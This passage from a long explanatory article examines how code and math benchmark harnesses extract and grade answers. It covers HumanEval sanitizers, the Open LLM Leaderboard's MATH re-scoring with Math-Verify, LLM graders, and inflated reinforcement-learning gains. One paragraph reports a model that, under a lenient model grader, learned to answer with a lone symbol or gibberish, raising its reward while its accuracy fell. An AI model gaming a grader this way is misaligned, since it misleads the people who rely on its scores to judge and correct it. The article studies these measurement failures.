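2. It builds a syntax tree of this text and lists the imports, classes, functions and variable assignments at the top level. It skips any function without a `return` statement and any name that it has already seen.
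3. It starts from the required function, finds every name used in its definition, then every name used in those definitions, and continues until it finds no more.
4. It outputs the imports and the definitions that it reached, and discards everything else.

Unlike the 2021 stop strings, the sanitizer keeps a helper function `add_one` defined below `incr_list`, because `incr_list` refers to it. It drops any example calls and `assert` lines that the model adds afterwards, so a mistake in the model's own test no longer makes a correct function fail.

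The rule about `return` statements helps when the harness prepends the prompt to a response that already repeats the whole function. The text then contains two definitions of `incr_list`, and the first is the prompt's unfinished version, with only a docstring. The sanitizer skips the first, which has no `return` statement, and keeps the complete one.

The same rule removes helpers that don't return a value, such as a function that adds visited points to a shared list. The main function then calls a helper that no longer exists. The adaptation also drops functions with a decorator, such as `@lru_cache`, which tells Python to remember earlier results, because it has no case for them. If a model writes a faulty version of `incr_list` and then a corrected one in the same block, the sanitizer keeps the first, although Python would run the second.

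Searching for the longest valid text has the same weakness as choosing the longest block. If a reply has a two-line function in one block and ten lines of tests in another, the search keeps the tests and drops the function. The search also can't use an indented function body by itself, because Python doesn't accept indentation at the start of a program, so the harness needs to put the prompt back first. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps—or One* (Peng, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) does this for HumanEval. Its harness cuts at stop strings, removes a fence if there is one, then looks for the longest valid text in the first 100 lines.

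### How much cleaning changes scores

*Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of a related method. Its benchmark removes a piece of a working program and asks the model to fill the gap. In one example, the gap is the line inside a loop that computes the next Fibonacci number, and the line after the loop prints the result. A model may fill the gap correctly but then repeat the print line, which spoils the program's output.

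Their truncation algorithm deletes lines from the end of the model's text, one at a time, until the remaining text forms a complete code block and the program around it keeps its original structure. They scored eight models with and without this step on filling gaps where a whole block of code is missing.

| Model | Pass@1 without truncation | Pass@1 with truncation | Compile errors without | Compile errors with |
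|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 0.0% | 25.9% | 99.9% | 17.9% |
| CodeLLaMa-34B | 1.0% | 38.5% | 94.5% | 14.7% |
| CodeLLaMa-13B | 16.4% | 41.4% | 64.6% | 10.9% |
| InCoder-6B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 31.2% | 25.3% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 42.1% | 25.4% | 22.9% |
| StarCoder | 42.7% | 44.1% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 59.7% | 60.8% | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Truncation moves CodeLLaMa-13B from 5.4 points behind InCoder-6B to 16.2 points ahead, and shrinks GPT-4's lead over CodeLLaMa-13B from 25.3 points to 0.7. If the truncated scores are close to the true ones, the harness without truncation missed about 60% of CodeLLaMa-13B's correct answers and only 3% of StarCoder's. This difference in m, in the equation for grading errors, is large enough to reverse a ranking even though every model had the same grader.

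Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to training. InCoder was trained to fill gaps, so it tends to stop when the gap is full. CodeLLaMa-13B was trained mostly to continue code from left to right, and it often keeps writing. The prompt format also affected scores. CodeGen-16B scored 15.2% with a prompt that repeats the start of the program after an instruction, and 25.9% with one that puts the end of the program first. InCoder scored 25.2%, so CodeGen-16B looks much worse with the first prompt and slightly better with the second.

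These gains are probably larger than truncation would produce in a HumanEval harness, because surplus text does more damage in the middle of a program than at the end. The small gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also weak evidence of how markdown fences affect scores, because Gong and colleagues extract code from markdown in a separate step, and the comparison appears to change only the truncation that follows it.

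Cleaning also changes what the compile-error column measures. Peng and colleagues point out that their compile-error rate describes the code left after sanitizing, not the model's raw text. A model could write a broken line in every reply and still have a low rate if the sanitizer removed those lines. Peng and colleagues count a reply with no usable code as empty and don't run it, whereas Gong and colleagues count such replies as compile errors. The two papers' rates would therefore differ even on identical outputs.

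### New versions of HumanEval and MBPP

EvalPlus also changed the tests. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but an average of 764 tests for each. It also corrected 18 of the original reference solutions. In one, a missing pair of brackets made the function treat 31 December 1999 as an invalid date. The new tests lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 76.2%. They also changed some rankings. Phind-CodeLlama was 1.9 points behind ChatGPT on the old tests and 3.7 points ahead on the new ones.

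The datasets have continued to change under the same names. EvalPlus's release notes list corrections to twelve HumanEval problems in version 0.2.0 and more in other releases. In the example output in the project's instructions, GPT-4 scores 88.4% on the original tests, as in the paper, but 76.8% on HumanEval+, compared with the paper's 76.2%. The difference is one problem, which the corrections may explain.

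MBPP+, the expanded version of MBPP, changed more. Its first version had 399 tasks, and the second has 378 because the developers removed 21 whose original tests were wrong. They also improved the reference answers and told users to expect scores about four points higher. Removing the tasks could account for most of that increase. A model that solved 284 tasks, none of them among those removed, would go from 71.2% to 75.1% with the same code. A weaker model that solved 150 of the remaining tasks would gain only 2.1 points, so subtracting four points from every new score wouldn't make them all comparable with old scores.

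Some scores labeled MBPP+ come from runs without the extra tests. Peng and colleagues used the 378 tasks with only their basic tests and warn against comparing the results with scores from the full set. Even with the same version, a correct program can time out on a slow or overloaded machine, because EvalPlus limits each problem to one second or four times the reference solution's running time, whichever is longer.

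### Output formats in 2026

Newer models still need code extraction, partly because software often asks them for code in a structured format. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) tested five OpenAI models on HumanEval+ with three output formats: free text, JSON (a data format in which the program is a quoted string) and XML (which puts the program between named tags). It combined each format with three levels of urgency in the prompt and three personas, such as a senior Python developer, for a total of 27 conditions and 22,140 graded answers.

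Jadhav and colleagues had to correct their JSON extractor before it worked. A JSON string can't contain an actual line break, so the model writes a backslash and an `n`, which the JSON parser turns into a new line. Models sometimes write two backslashes, and the parser then leaves a literal backslash and `n` in the code. The whole program ends up on one line, and Python rejects it. They report that pass rates fall to near zero if the harness doesn't correct this.

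The obvious correction replaces every remaining backslash followed by `n` with a line break. This fixes these one-line programs but breaks a correctly encoded program that contains `"\n".join(lines)`, because it splits the quoted string across two lines. Applying the correction only to decoded programs without line breaks would avoid most of these errors.

With a working extractor, scores differed modestly between formats. GPT-4o-mini averaged 78.1% with free text, 75.4% with JSON and 82.0% with XML. GPT-4o averaged 83.6%, 81.0% and 86.0%, in the same order. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, the three formats were within about a point of each other. Without the correction, a researcher could have concluded that JSON destroys a model's ability to program, when these models scored less than three points lower with JSON than with free text.

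The result for o3-mini, a reasoning model, suggests that the free-text extractor may have had problems too. The model scored 59.8% with no persona, urgency or required format, and about 88% with JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed format complements the model's hidden reasoning. But they also report at least 77% for every condition with any added instruction, including those that only assign a persona or add urgency. Telling the model it is a developer seems unlikely to improve its Python by 17 points. The added instructions may have changed how the model laid out its answer, and so whether the extractor found the code. Reading the failed replies would show whether this happened.

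An unusually low baseline also affects the study's main finding, that instructions which are harmless alone can do damage together. The predicted score for three combined instructions is the baseline plus the gain from each instruction alone, which equals the sum of the three single-instruction scores minus twice the baseline. If the grader missed correct answers worth three points in the baseline only, the prediction would be six points too high. For GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency, the prediction was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%. The prediction is higher than the model's best score in any of the 27 conditions, 84.8%, so at least part of the 12.2-point shortfall may come from adding the gains together.

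### Is runnable text part of the task?

Researchers disagree about whether a harness should make these repairs. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) use several stages of code extraction on MBPP so that small formatting errors don't make a model's reasoning look worse than it is. Gong and colleagues similarly describe surplus code as hiding what CodeLLaMa can do. On this view, the harness should extract the function and ignore the fences and explanations, as a person reading the reply would.

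The argument against repairing replies is that, as Jadhav and colleagues note, many systems pass a model's output straight to another program. If that program expects JSON and can't parse the reply, the system fails even if the reply contains a correct function. A benchmark that repairs every reply would overstate how well the model works in such a system, unless the system makes the same repairs.

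The case for cleaning model output is stronger for HumanEval. Its prompt doesn't specify a format, so a chat model that adds a code fence violates no instruction. The original harness also removed surplus text, using stop strings to cut off whatever Codex wrote after the function. Leaving a chat model's fences in would therefore hold it to a stricter standard than the base models of 2021.

When the prompt does ask for code only, a model that adds an explanation has failed part of the task. Adding that instruction to every prompt wouldn't remove the disagreement, because it could change the code itself, which is why Bruni and colleagues left it out of their first prompt.

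A harness can use the same replies to measure coding and formatting separately. EvalPlus's `evalplus.syncheck` tool lists the programs that don't compile, and its instructions suggest running it before and after cleaning. Jadhav and colleagues' harness records which extraction method worked for each answer. If a model's code passes only after the harness repairs the JSON, the harness can count it as both a correct program and a formatting failure.

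## 2024–2025: Correcting the Open LLM Leaderboard's math scores

A 2024 dispute over math scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of several thousand models, was also about whether a harness should penalize a model for formatting errors. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, had started the leaderboard after its researchers failed to reproduce published scores. Most of those scores came from prompts or settings that favored a particular model. The leaderboard instead ran every model on the same questions with one fixed version of lm-evaluation-harness.

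Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* announced a second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2024, with six benchmarks. One was the hardest level of MATH, with 1,324 test problems, which required answers in "a very specific output format". The required format was Minerva's closing sentence, and the worked examples in the prompt demonstrated it.

In the leaderboard's first version, the GSM8K task stopped generation at a colon, which unintentionally penalized wordy models. Several models, mostly from the company 01-ai, scored zero on the task for this reason but later did respectably on the hard MATH problems.

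### Scores near zero

In July 2024, the user invalid-access (2024) asked in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* why Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a large chat model from Meta, scored only 2.72% on these problems (36 correct answers out of 1,324). When Hugging Face launched the leaderboard, it had noticed that chat versions sometimes scored far below their base models. It took this as a sign that some chat training damages math ability by making models too verbose. The scores alone could equally mean that the grader couldn't find the models' answers.

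In *phi-3-small-128k MATH Lvl 5 is 0*, huu-ontocord asked whether formatting had caused a Microsoft model's score of zero. A maintainer repeated the evaluation, got the same score and suggested that the benchmark was simply hard for this model. That may be true, but a second run with the same grader repeats any grading error, so someone has to read the model's replies to tell grading errors from wrong answers.

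In September, a user named SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and its base version in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, and passed on a Reddit comment that the leaderboard had counted correct results in the raw replies as invalid. A maintainer agreed, explaining that the model gave good answers but didn't copy the format of the worked examples, and that the Llama 3.1 chat models had the same problem. ChuckMcSneed raised the matter again in October, in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, and was also told that a mathematically correct answer outside the expected sentence didn't count.

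### Should following the format count?

Both sides agreed on the facts, but the maintainers defended the low scores. The argument for their position is that a few-shot prompt is an instruction given by example. People use such prompts to get data in a particular layout, and even an accurate reply is no use to them in a different one. If a chat model can't pick up a layout from a few examples, its training has removed an ability that its base version had, and a grader that accepts any layout would hide the loss. The maintainers thought Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 had gone through too much instruction tuning and were losing this ability, and they wanted the leaderboard to reveal models that had overfitted to one format. The leaderboard's purpose also supports their position. Its scores were comparable because the same rules applied to every model, and an exception for one model's usual format would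 encourage requests for more exceptions.

SandInTheDunes replied that a good answer is what counts for users in practice. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *xFinder* that such a test should measure knowledge and reasoning, not merely whether a model follows instructions. They also worry that fixed patterns reward developers for fitting a model's replies to them, which would make strict grading a poor test of general ability to follow a format.

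A more basic problem with using a single score for both math and formatting is that the same formatting fault lowers a stronger model's score more. A model loses a × m points to missed answers, where a is its true accuracy and m is the share of its correct answers that are missed. If two models never write the closing sentence, one that solves 60% of the problems loses 60 points and one that solves 5% loses five. A score of 2.72% therefore doesn't measure either skill separately.

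The leaderboard tested formatting separately with IFEval, another of its six benchmarks, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as "use format y". Chat models are usually better at obeying an explicit request than at copying an unexplained pattern, and the maintainers could fairly argue that these are different skills. In that case, pattern copying needed its own column, because readers would not expect a column headed MATH to measure it.

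In their October reply, the maintainers did say they were considering a looser format, to focus on "true mathematical capabilities". They also corrected a fault in the answer parsing that they had found with Meta's help. When MaziyarPanahi later compared the leaderboard with its published records in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, the leaderboard listed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct at 31%, while the records still showed a much lower score. A maintainer explained that the team had only extracted the answers again from the same replies and recalculated the average. The correction credited the model with roughly 375 more problems. If 31% was closer to the truth, the original extractor had missed about 91% of this model's correct answers.

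### How Math-Verify grades an answer

In early 2025 Hugging Face replaced the grader. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists examples of the old grader's errors at each of three stages. The first column of the table below shows the end of a reply, except in the last two rows, where it shows an answer and the answer key.

| Text | Stage | Old grader | Math-Verify |
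|---|---|---|---|
| `So it's \frac{1}{9}` | extraction | found nothing | 1/9 |
| `he has \boxed{5} cars` | extraction | found nothing | 5 |
| `(- \infty, -14) \cup (-3, \infty)` | conversion | found nothing | union of two open intervals |
| `2x + 4y + z - 19 = 0`, inside the required sentence | conversion | 0 | the whole equation |
| `1/3` and `0.333333` | comparison | no match | match |
| `k = 1` and `1` | comparison | no match | match |

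The equation weakens the maintainers' defense, because that reply followed the required format exactly and the grader still parsed it incorrectly. Minerva's normalisation keeps only what follows the last equals sign, which would explain the error. If the harness shortened the reference answer in the same way, it would also mark some wrong answers correct, since any two equations ending in "= 0" would match.

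Math-Verify works in three steps, described in Hugging Face's project description, *Math-Verify*. For example, the answer key for the earlier quadratic is `\frac{1-\sqrt{2}}{2}`, and a reply might end "The product is `$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}$`."

The program first extracts the answer by trying a list of search patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program starts with the last match. It returns the first match it can convert into a SymPy expression. The reply about the quadratic has no box and no "I hope it is correct", but a general pattern for LaTeX still finds the expression.

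Next, the program cleans up the LaTeX, dropping commands that affect only appearance and repairing common slips, so that `\frac13` becomes 1/3. It reads `x = 1` as 1, 10% as 0.1 and "10 cm" as 10. A formal grammar then turns the cleaned text into a SymPy expression. This lets the program work with the answer's mathematical structure, here a fraction, a minus sign and another fraction with a root in its numerator, instead of comparing strings of characters.

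The third step compares that structure with the key. The program first runs two quick tests, checking whether the strings are equal after normalisation and whether they differ only in order, like a + b and b + a. Both tests fail for the quadratic. The program then checks whether the numbers agree to a set precision or, like Minerva's grader, whether the difference simplifies to zero, as it does here. It compares sets and matrices element by element and intervals by their endpoints, and it accepts a < 2 when the key is 2 > a.

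Several of these conveniences affect which answers count as correct. Numerical precision is configurable, so a harness can accept or reject −0.207 for the quadratic. Dropping the unit lets "10 cm" match a key of 10, but it would also let "10 mm" match when the question asked for centimeters. An extractor that always looks for an answer will sometimes find a number in a reply that never reached a conclusion.

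### What the re-scoring changed

Hugging Face re-scored all 3,751 models on the leaderboard. On average, a model got credit for 61 more of the 1,324 problems, which raised its score by 4.66 points.

Gains varied widely around the average. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, because DeepSeek models usually box their answers and the old extractor didn't look in boxes. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the math ranking, and models derived from Qwen took almost all the places just below them. On the overall leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more. Unequal values of m can produce such reversals even when, as here, the same grader is used for every model.

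Gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), and a few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. Hugging Face suggests that answers in these subjects are often sets or matrices, which Math-Verify parses better. That could explain a 90-point gain only if nearly all the answers took that form. The loss of a × m points offers a simpler explanation. These are the easiest subjects, so models have more correct answers for a grader to miss. One AceMath model, for instance, scored 54% in algebra and 50% in prealgebra on a later run but 10% in intermediate algebra.

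Better answer extraction probably raised scores more than better algebraic comparison of answers. The project's description lists scores of 0.080 with the old harness, 0.129 with the grader from Qwen2.5-Math and 0.133 with Math-Verify. It doesn't name the model or the problems, but if all three graded the same replies, Qwen's grader achieved over nine tenths of Math-Verify's gain over the old harness. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from the Tülu 3 project that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to ten points.

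The same comparison is weaker evidence for the project's claim that Math-Verify is the most accurate of the three graders. It shows only which grader accepts the most answers, so a grader that accepted every answer, including wrong ones, would score 1.0.

On 14 March 2025, a month after the re-scoring, a Hugging Face employee posting as burtenshaw announced that the corrected leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a list of leaderboards run by others. One user complained in reply that people who train their own models could no longer measure them against official figures. Old figures remain in circulation, and MATH scores quoted from the leaderboard before the February 2025 re-scoring were computed differently from those quoted after it.

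In *Cannot replicate leaderboard MATH scores*, a user ran the public harness on AceMath-1.5B-Instruct and couldn't reproduce its corrected leaderboard score. The run's seven subject scores average 29.6%, weighted by number of problems. The user asked for the exact code version and command. The user's command doesn't turn on the model's chat template, which might account for some of the difference.

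### What symbolic comparison still misses

Researchers soon found problems in Math-Verify beyond the listed ones that Hugging Face wrote it had "completely fixed". *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) audited replies on MATH-500 by hand and found that Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{4}` when the answer key was `\frac{1}{4}`, though the original MATH rules treat the two as equal. Both graders also rejected the answer `C` when the key was `\text{(C)}`.

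The failure on `\dfrac` may come from how the harness called Math-Verify. The developers of Skywork-OR1, a reasoning model, chose this grader after comparing several rule-based graders with human judgments. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) explains that passing Math-Verify the bare answer key could change the mathematical expression, so the developers had to put the key inside `\boxed{}` first. Two papers can therefore both report using Math-Verify and still grade the same reply differently.

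*Where the Verifier Fails* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) measured how much such choices matter by rewriting answer keys in ways that can't change their meaning. Every rewrite is therefore known to be correct without human labeling, and any rejection is a grader error. Across 307,420 verdicts, the four grader configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of them. These rates don't estimate m for a real benchmark, because models use some notations more often than others. But differences in spacing and punctuation, which are common in real replies, caused 93% of one configuration's failures on rewrites it should have handled.

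The audit also found that one grader wrongly accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand, which is sensible for decimals but wrong for counting problems, would have this effect.

### Language models as graders

Some correct answers can't be matched to the key by any reasonable set of rules. In one problem in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the key gives an angle as π/4 and the model answers 45°. In another, the key is `C_n^4`, the number of ways to choose four items from n, and the model writes it out as a fraction. A person can immediately tell that both answers are right, and a language model can often recognize this too if the harness prompts it to compare the answer with the key.

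*From Accuracy to Robustness* compares the two approaches on 8,000 replies to problems from four math datasets. GPT-4o labeled each reply as correct or incorrect. Its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000, which included some science questions. The table gives results for replies from one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on the easiest and hardest datasets for the rules. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

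| Grader | Missed on MATH | Missed on Skywork-OR1 | Precision on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl's rules (mainly string comparison) | 8% | 22% | 100% |
| Qwen-Math's rules (symbolic) | 5% | 14% | 100% |
| Math-Verify (symbolic) | 5% | 12% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 28% | 95% |
| Math-Verify, then the same 1.5B model | 2% | 10% | 95% |
| general-verifier (a 1.5B model trained to grade) | 2% | 4% | 98% |
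| Math-Verify, then general-verifier | 0.4% | 2% | 98% |

Symbolic comparison removes nearly half of string comparison's errors on the harder set. A small general model used alone does worse than any of the rules, partly because it reasons too much about easy cases. It is more useful for rechecking answers that the rules have rejected. Rechecking can only add accepted answers, so m falls and f stays the same or rises.

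On an easy benchmark, where most answers are right, precision makes f look smaller than it is. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are right and the grader accepts 95% of those, with a precision of 99%. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 855 correct ones and about nine of the 100 wrong ones, so f is nearly 9%.

*TinyV* reports that a rule-based grader rejected 226,000 replies, of which two language models judged 38.5% to be correct. A manual check of 200 replies judged correct found only one error. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected replies, not the share of correct answers that the grader missed. It can be high simply because a strong model gives few wrong answers.

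Model graders tend to err in the other direction, by crediting wrong answers. In the MATH-500 study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker missed 10.4% of correct answers and credited no wrong ones, while a language model missed 16.2% of correct answers and credited 33.6% of wrong ones. If a model truly solves 70% of the problems, its score would be 62.7% with the rule-based checker and 68.7% with the language model. The language model's score is closer only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel at that level. If a better model solves 80%, the scores would be 71.7% and 73.8%. The true ten-point gap between the two models would therefore shrink to nine points with the rule-based checker and five with the language model, which makes the rule-based checker better for comparing models even though its scores are less accurate.

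The tendency has exceptions. In another study in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested model graders on harder material, using 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with a long reply from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Subject experts judged 45% of the replies correct. The best grader in the main results, Qwen3-14B, agreed with the experts on 85.4% of the math verdicts. xVerify-8B-I, a model trained specifically for grading, agreed on 81.6%. It missed 44% of the correct math answers but under 4% of the correct chemistry answers.

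A grader's published accuracy on one dataset is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. A related grader, xVerify-3B-Ia, missed 1% of correct answers to MATH problems in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and 43% of the correct math answers in VerifyBench. The two tests used replies from different models and labels from different judges, but the gap is probably due mainly to the difficulty of the answers.

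Li and colleagues conclude that specialized graders are more accurate but too strict, while general models accept more of both right and wrong answers. The claim about general models needs some caution because some of the reported numbers may be misprints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepts 92% of correct math answers when limited to eight tokens of output and 48% when limited to four thousand, yet its accuracy barely changes, from 78.2% to 77.9%. This model gives its verdict without reasoning first, so the limit should make little difference. The recall figures for two xVerify models also appear to be swapped between the tables for these two limits. The study can't show whether models grade such questions better than rules do, because it includes no rule-based grader.

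Stronger judges do better, at least on simple answers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used GPT-5 as its judge and checked it against exact matching on questions with whole-number answers. The two agreed on 99.31% of 70,431 replies, and GPT-5 was the more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements. But the comparison leaves out another 24,641 replies to these questions, about a quarter of the total, because the matching rules found no answer in them. Those are the replies for which a model judge would be useful.

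*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) graded 400 replies with both a strict chain of symbolic checks, ending with Math-Verify, and an 8-billion-parameter language model. Whenever the two disagreed, the checks had rejected the answer and the model had accepted it. GPT-5.5, used as the judge, found that most of these answers were correct but the checks couldn't parse them, and it overruled only one of 997 acceptances. The paper puts the checks' false-credit rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. That bound is for all 400 replies, and the rate among wrong replies alone, f, could be higher.

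A harness can also use a language model only to extract answers. Yu and colleagues trained small models to find the final answer in a reply, leaving the harness to compare it with the answer key. Their smallest model, with 500 million parameters, extracted 93.4% of answers correctly on tasks it hadn't seen in training, compared with 74.4% for the search patterns of the best existing harness. Most of these tasks were multiple choice or classification, so the figures are weaker evidence about extracting long math expressions. The GSM8K result is more relevant to the leaderboard's problem. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% with the patterns of three different harnesses, and 80.2% with the trained extractor. One existing harness was already accurate here, but a reader who saw only the 2.2% score couldn't have known that it was wrong.

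Unlike rules, model graders can accept replies that contain no answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* tested this by replacing answers with 13 kinds of empty or misleading text. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B accepted symbols such as a lone opening brace 44% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.2% for xVerify-3B-Ia. A model is unlikely to answer a benchmark question with a lone brace, so the risk is small in ordinary scoring. It is greater when the same grader supplies the reward in training. After about 450 training steps with one such grader, a model had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish, and its reward rose while its real accuracy fell.

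## 2025–2026: Base-model scores and the gains credited to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on math problems rewards whatever the grader accepts, so a model may get better at math or only learn to put its answers where the extractor can find them. In rarer, extreme cases, it learns to produce gibberish that the grader marks as correct. Papers usually report a gain, which is the trained model's score minus the score of the model it started from, often a base model.

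Using the same harness for both models doesn't protect this subtraction. Let a₀ and a₁ be the true shares of problems that the model solves before and after training, and m₀ and m₁ the shares of its correct answers that the grader misses. If the grader gives no false credit,

reported gain = (a₁ − a₀) + (a₀m₀ − a₁m₁).

The first bracket is the improvement in the answers. The second is the format gain, which comes from writing answers where the extractor searches for them. Suppose a base model solves 60% of the problems and the grader misses a quarter of its correct answers, while the trained model solves 65% and the grader misses 2% of its correct answers. The reported scores are 45.0% and 63.7%. Of the 18.7-point gain, 5 points come from better answers and 13.7 from format.

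The prompt causes a separate problem because it can change a₀ itself. With an unsuitable prompt, a base model may give a wrong answer to a problem it could have solved. A better extractor can't recover a correct answer that the model never gave, and if training only undoes the prompt's effect, the gain will look like new ability.

### The dispute over starting scores

In May 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, an essay about seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. Several of these papers reported large improvements from random rewards, or from no outside reward at all. The essay compares each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with the score reported for the same model by its developer or an independent evaluation. In most of the papers, this starting score was much lower. In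 several, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did in independent evaluations.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math, with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by almost 29 points from a starting score of 49.4%, while random rewards raised it by 21.4 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) had reported a score of 64.3% for the same model with a simple zero-shot prompt. Chandak and his co-authors pointed out that two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8%. According to Lyu's summary, *A Sober Look* also found that reasoning benchmarks were highly sensitive to implementation choices and warned that formatting could produce false gains.

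Graphcore Research's note *Spurious Rewards* subtracts about 15 points from every reported gain to allow for the low starting score. That leaves about 15 points for rewarding correct answers, 10 for rewarding only wrong answers, 5 for random rewards and none for rewarding any reply that contains a boxed answer.

A reader of the essay objected to this kind of subtraction because a better harness might add 15 points to the trained models too, leaving the gains intact. The essay's authors agreed that someone should test all the models in one setup, but said that to their knowledge the papers' trained models hadn't been released. The reader concluded that the papers give too little evidence for confidence in their claims, which is milder than what the essay's title suggests.

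Judging by a rough check of the published figures, most of the shortfall in the base model's starting score was probably specific to that model. The model trained on correct rewards scored about 78%. If the low starting score came only from missed answers, the harness missed 23% of the base model's correct ones. If it also missed 23% of the trained model's correct answers, that model's true score would be 102%. If it instead took 15 points off both scores, the trained model's true score would be 93%, which is possible but far above the 80-odd percent that Qwen's own chat version scores on the full MATH test. Missed answers may not explain the whole shortfall, since the prompts also differed.

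For the other six papers, the table follows a summary in Baobao Algorithm Notes' *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a blog article.

| What the training rewarded | Problem with the starting score |
|---|---|
| The model's confidence in its own reasoning | The base model didn't follow the GSM8K answer format. Asked for a box, it beat the trained model |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | A temperature that lowered the base score, and different procedures before and after training |
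| The model's certainty about its own output | No worked examples and an unsuitable answer format. With examples, the base model did as well or better |
| A high probability for the reference answer | A temperature of 0, which the model's documentation advises against |
| Low entropy, meaning predictions concentrated on a few tokens | A temperature that was too low |
| Agreement among the model's own answers | A base score below what others obtain, perhaps because of the temperature or the prompt |

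Only two of these six cases are clearly about answer format, and temperature comes up at least as often. The essay is therefore evidence that starting scores were unreliable, but not that extractors were the main reason.

*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's June 2025 follow-up, reported that the results held up across several prompts. When the team put the question inside meaningless placeholder text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt. The placeholder text beat every established prompt the team tried, including Hochlehnert and colleagues'. Adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python." to the usual prompt had already raised this model's score by 15.0 points and a smaller model's by 24.2.

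The discovery supports the critics, because adding nonsense text to the prompt, with no training, raised the score nearly as much as training with random rewards. But it also helps the other side by making the correct starting score harder to determine. If the baseline should be the highest score under any prompt, then 64.3% is also too low, and trained models should be tested with a similar search for a favorable prompt.

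### A reward for the box alone

Training with a reward for format alone seems like a direct way to measure how much of a gain comes from format. Shao and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its reply contained `\boxed{}`, whatever was inside. Three accounts of their study give different results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500: *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, a co-author's article in the Interconnects newsletter; the early summary that Chandak and colleagues quote; and the abstract of the later paper.

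| Reward | Newsletter | Early summary | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +24.6 | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Most common answer among the model's own | +23.2 | +26.5 | +27.1 |
| One training example | +21.4 | +24.4 | +26.0 |
| Only incorrect answers | +21.2 | +24.6 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.8 | +21.4 | +21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | +19.8 | +16.4 | +13.8 |

The box reward recovers 80% of the gain from correct rewards in the newsletter, 57% in the early summary and 47% in the paper. The paper's figure of 13.8 points is the one to cite, but these percentages vary too much to treat "about half" as a precise result.

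The 13.8 points are also not a measure of format gain alone. A random reward doesn't favor boxed answers, yet in the paper it raised the score by more than the box reward did. Training on either reward changes other behavior, such as how long the model reasons before it answers, and some of those changes produce more correct answers. The later abstract of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that the random-reward gain comes from a bias in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO clips each update to limit how far it can change the model, and this clipping can strengthen behavior that was already likely. On this account, the outcome depends on the model's existing tendencies because the random reward carries no information.

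That would explain why the effect appears in some models but not others. The same rewards often failed on two other model families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that such shortcuts fail on tasks unfamiliar to the model, where standard reinforcement learning can still succeed.

Training on one example similarly raised the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, a gain of 37.6 points. In the same study, the model gained 27.4 points without any reward for its answers, a result that CityU Miao Lab's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* examines. Lyu notes that a format reward alone also recovers most of the one-example gain.

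### Prompts, templates and first words

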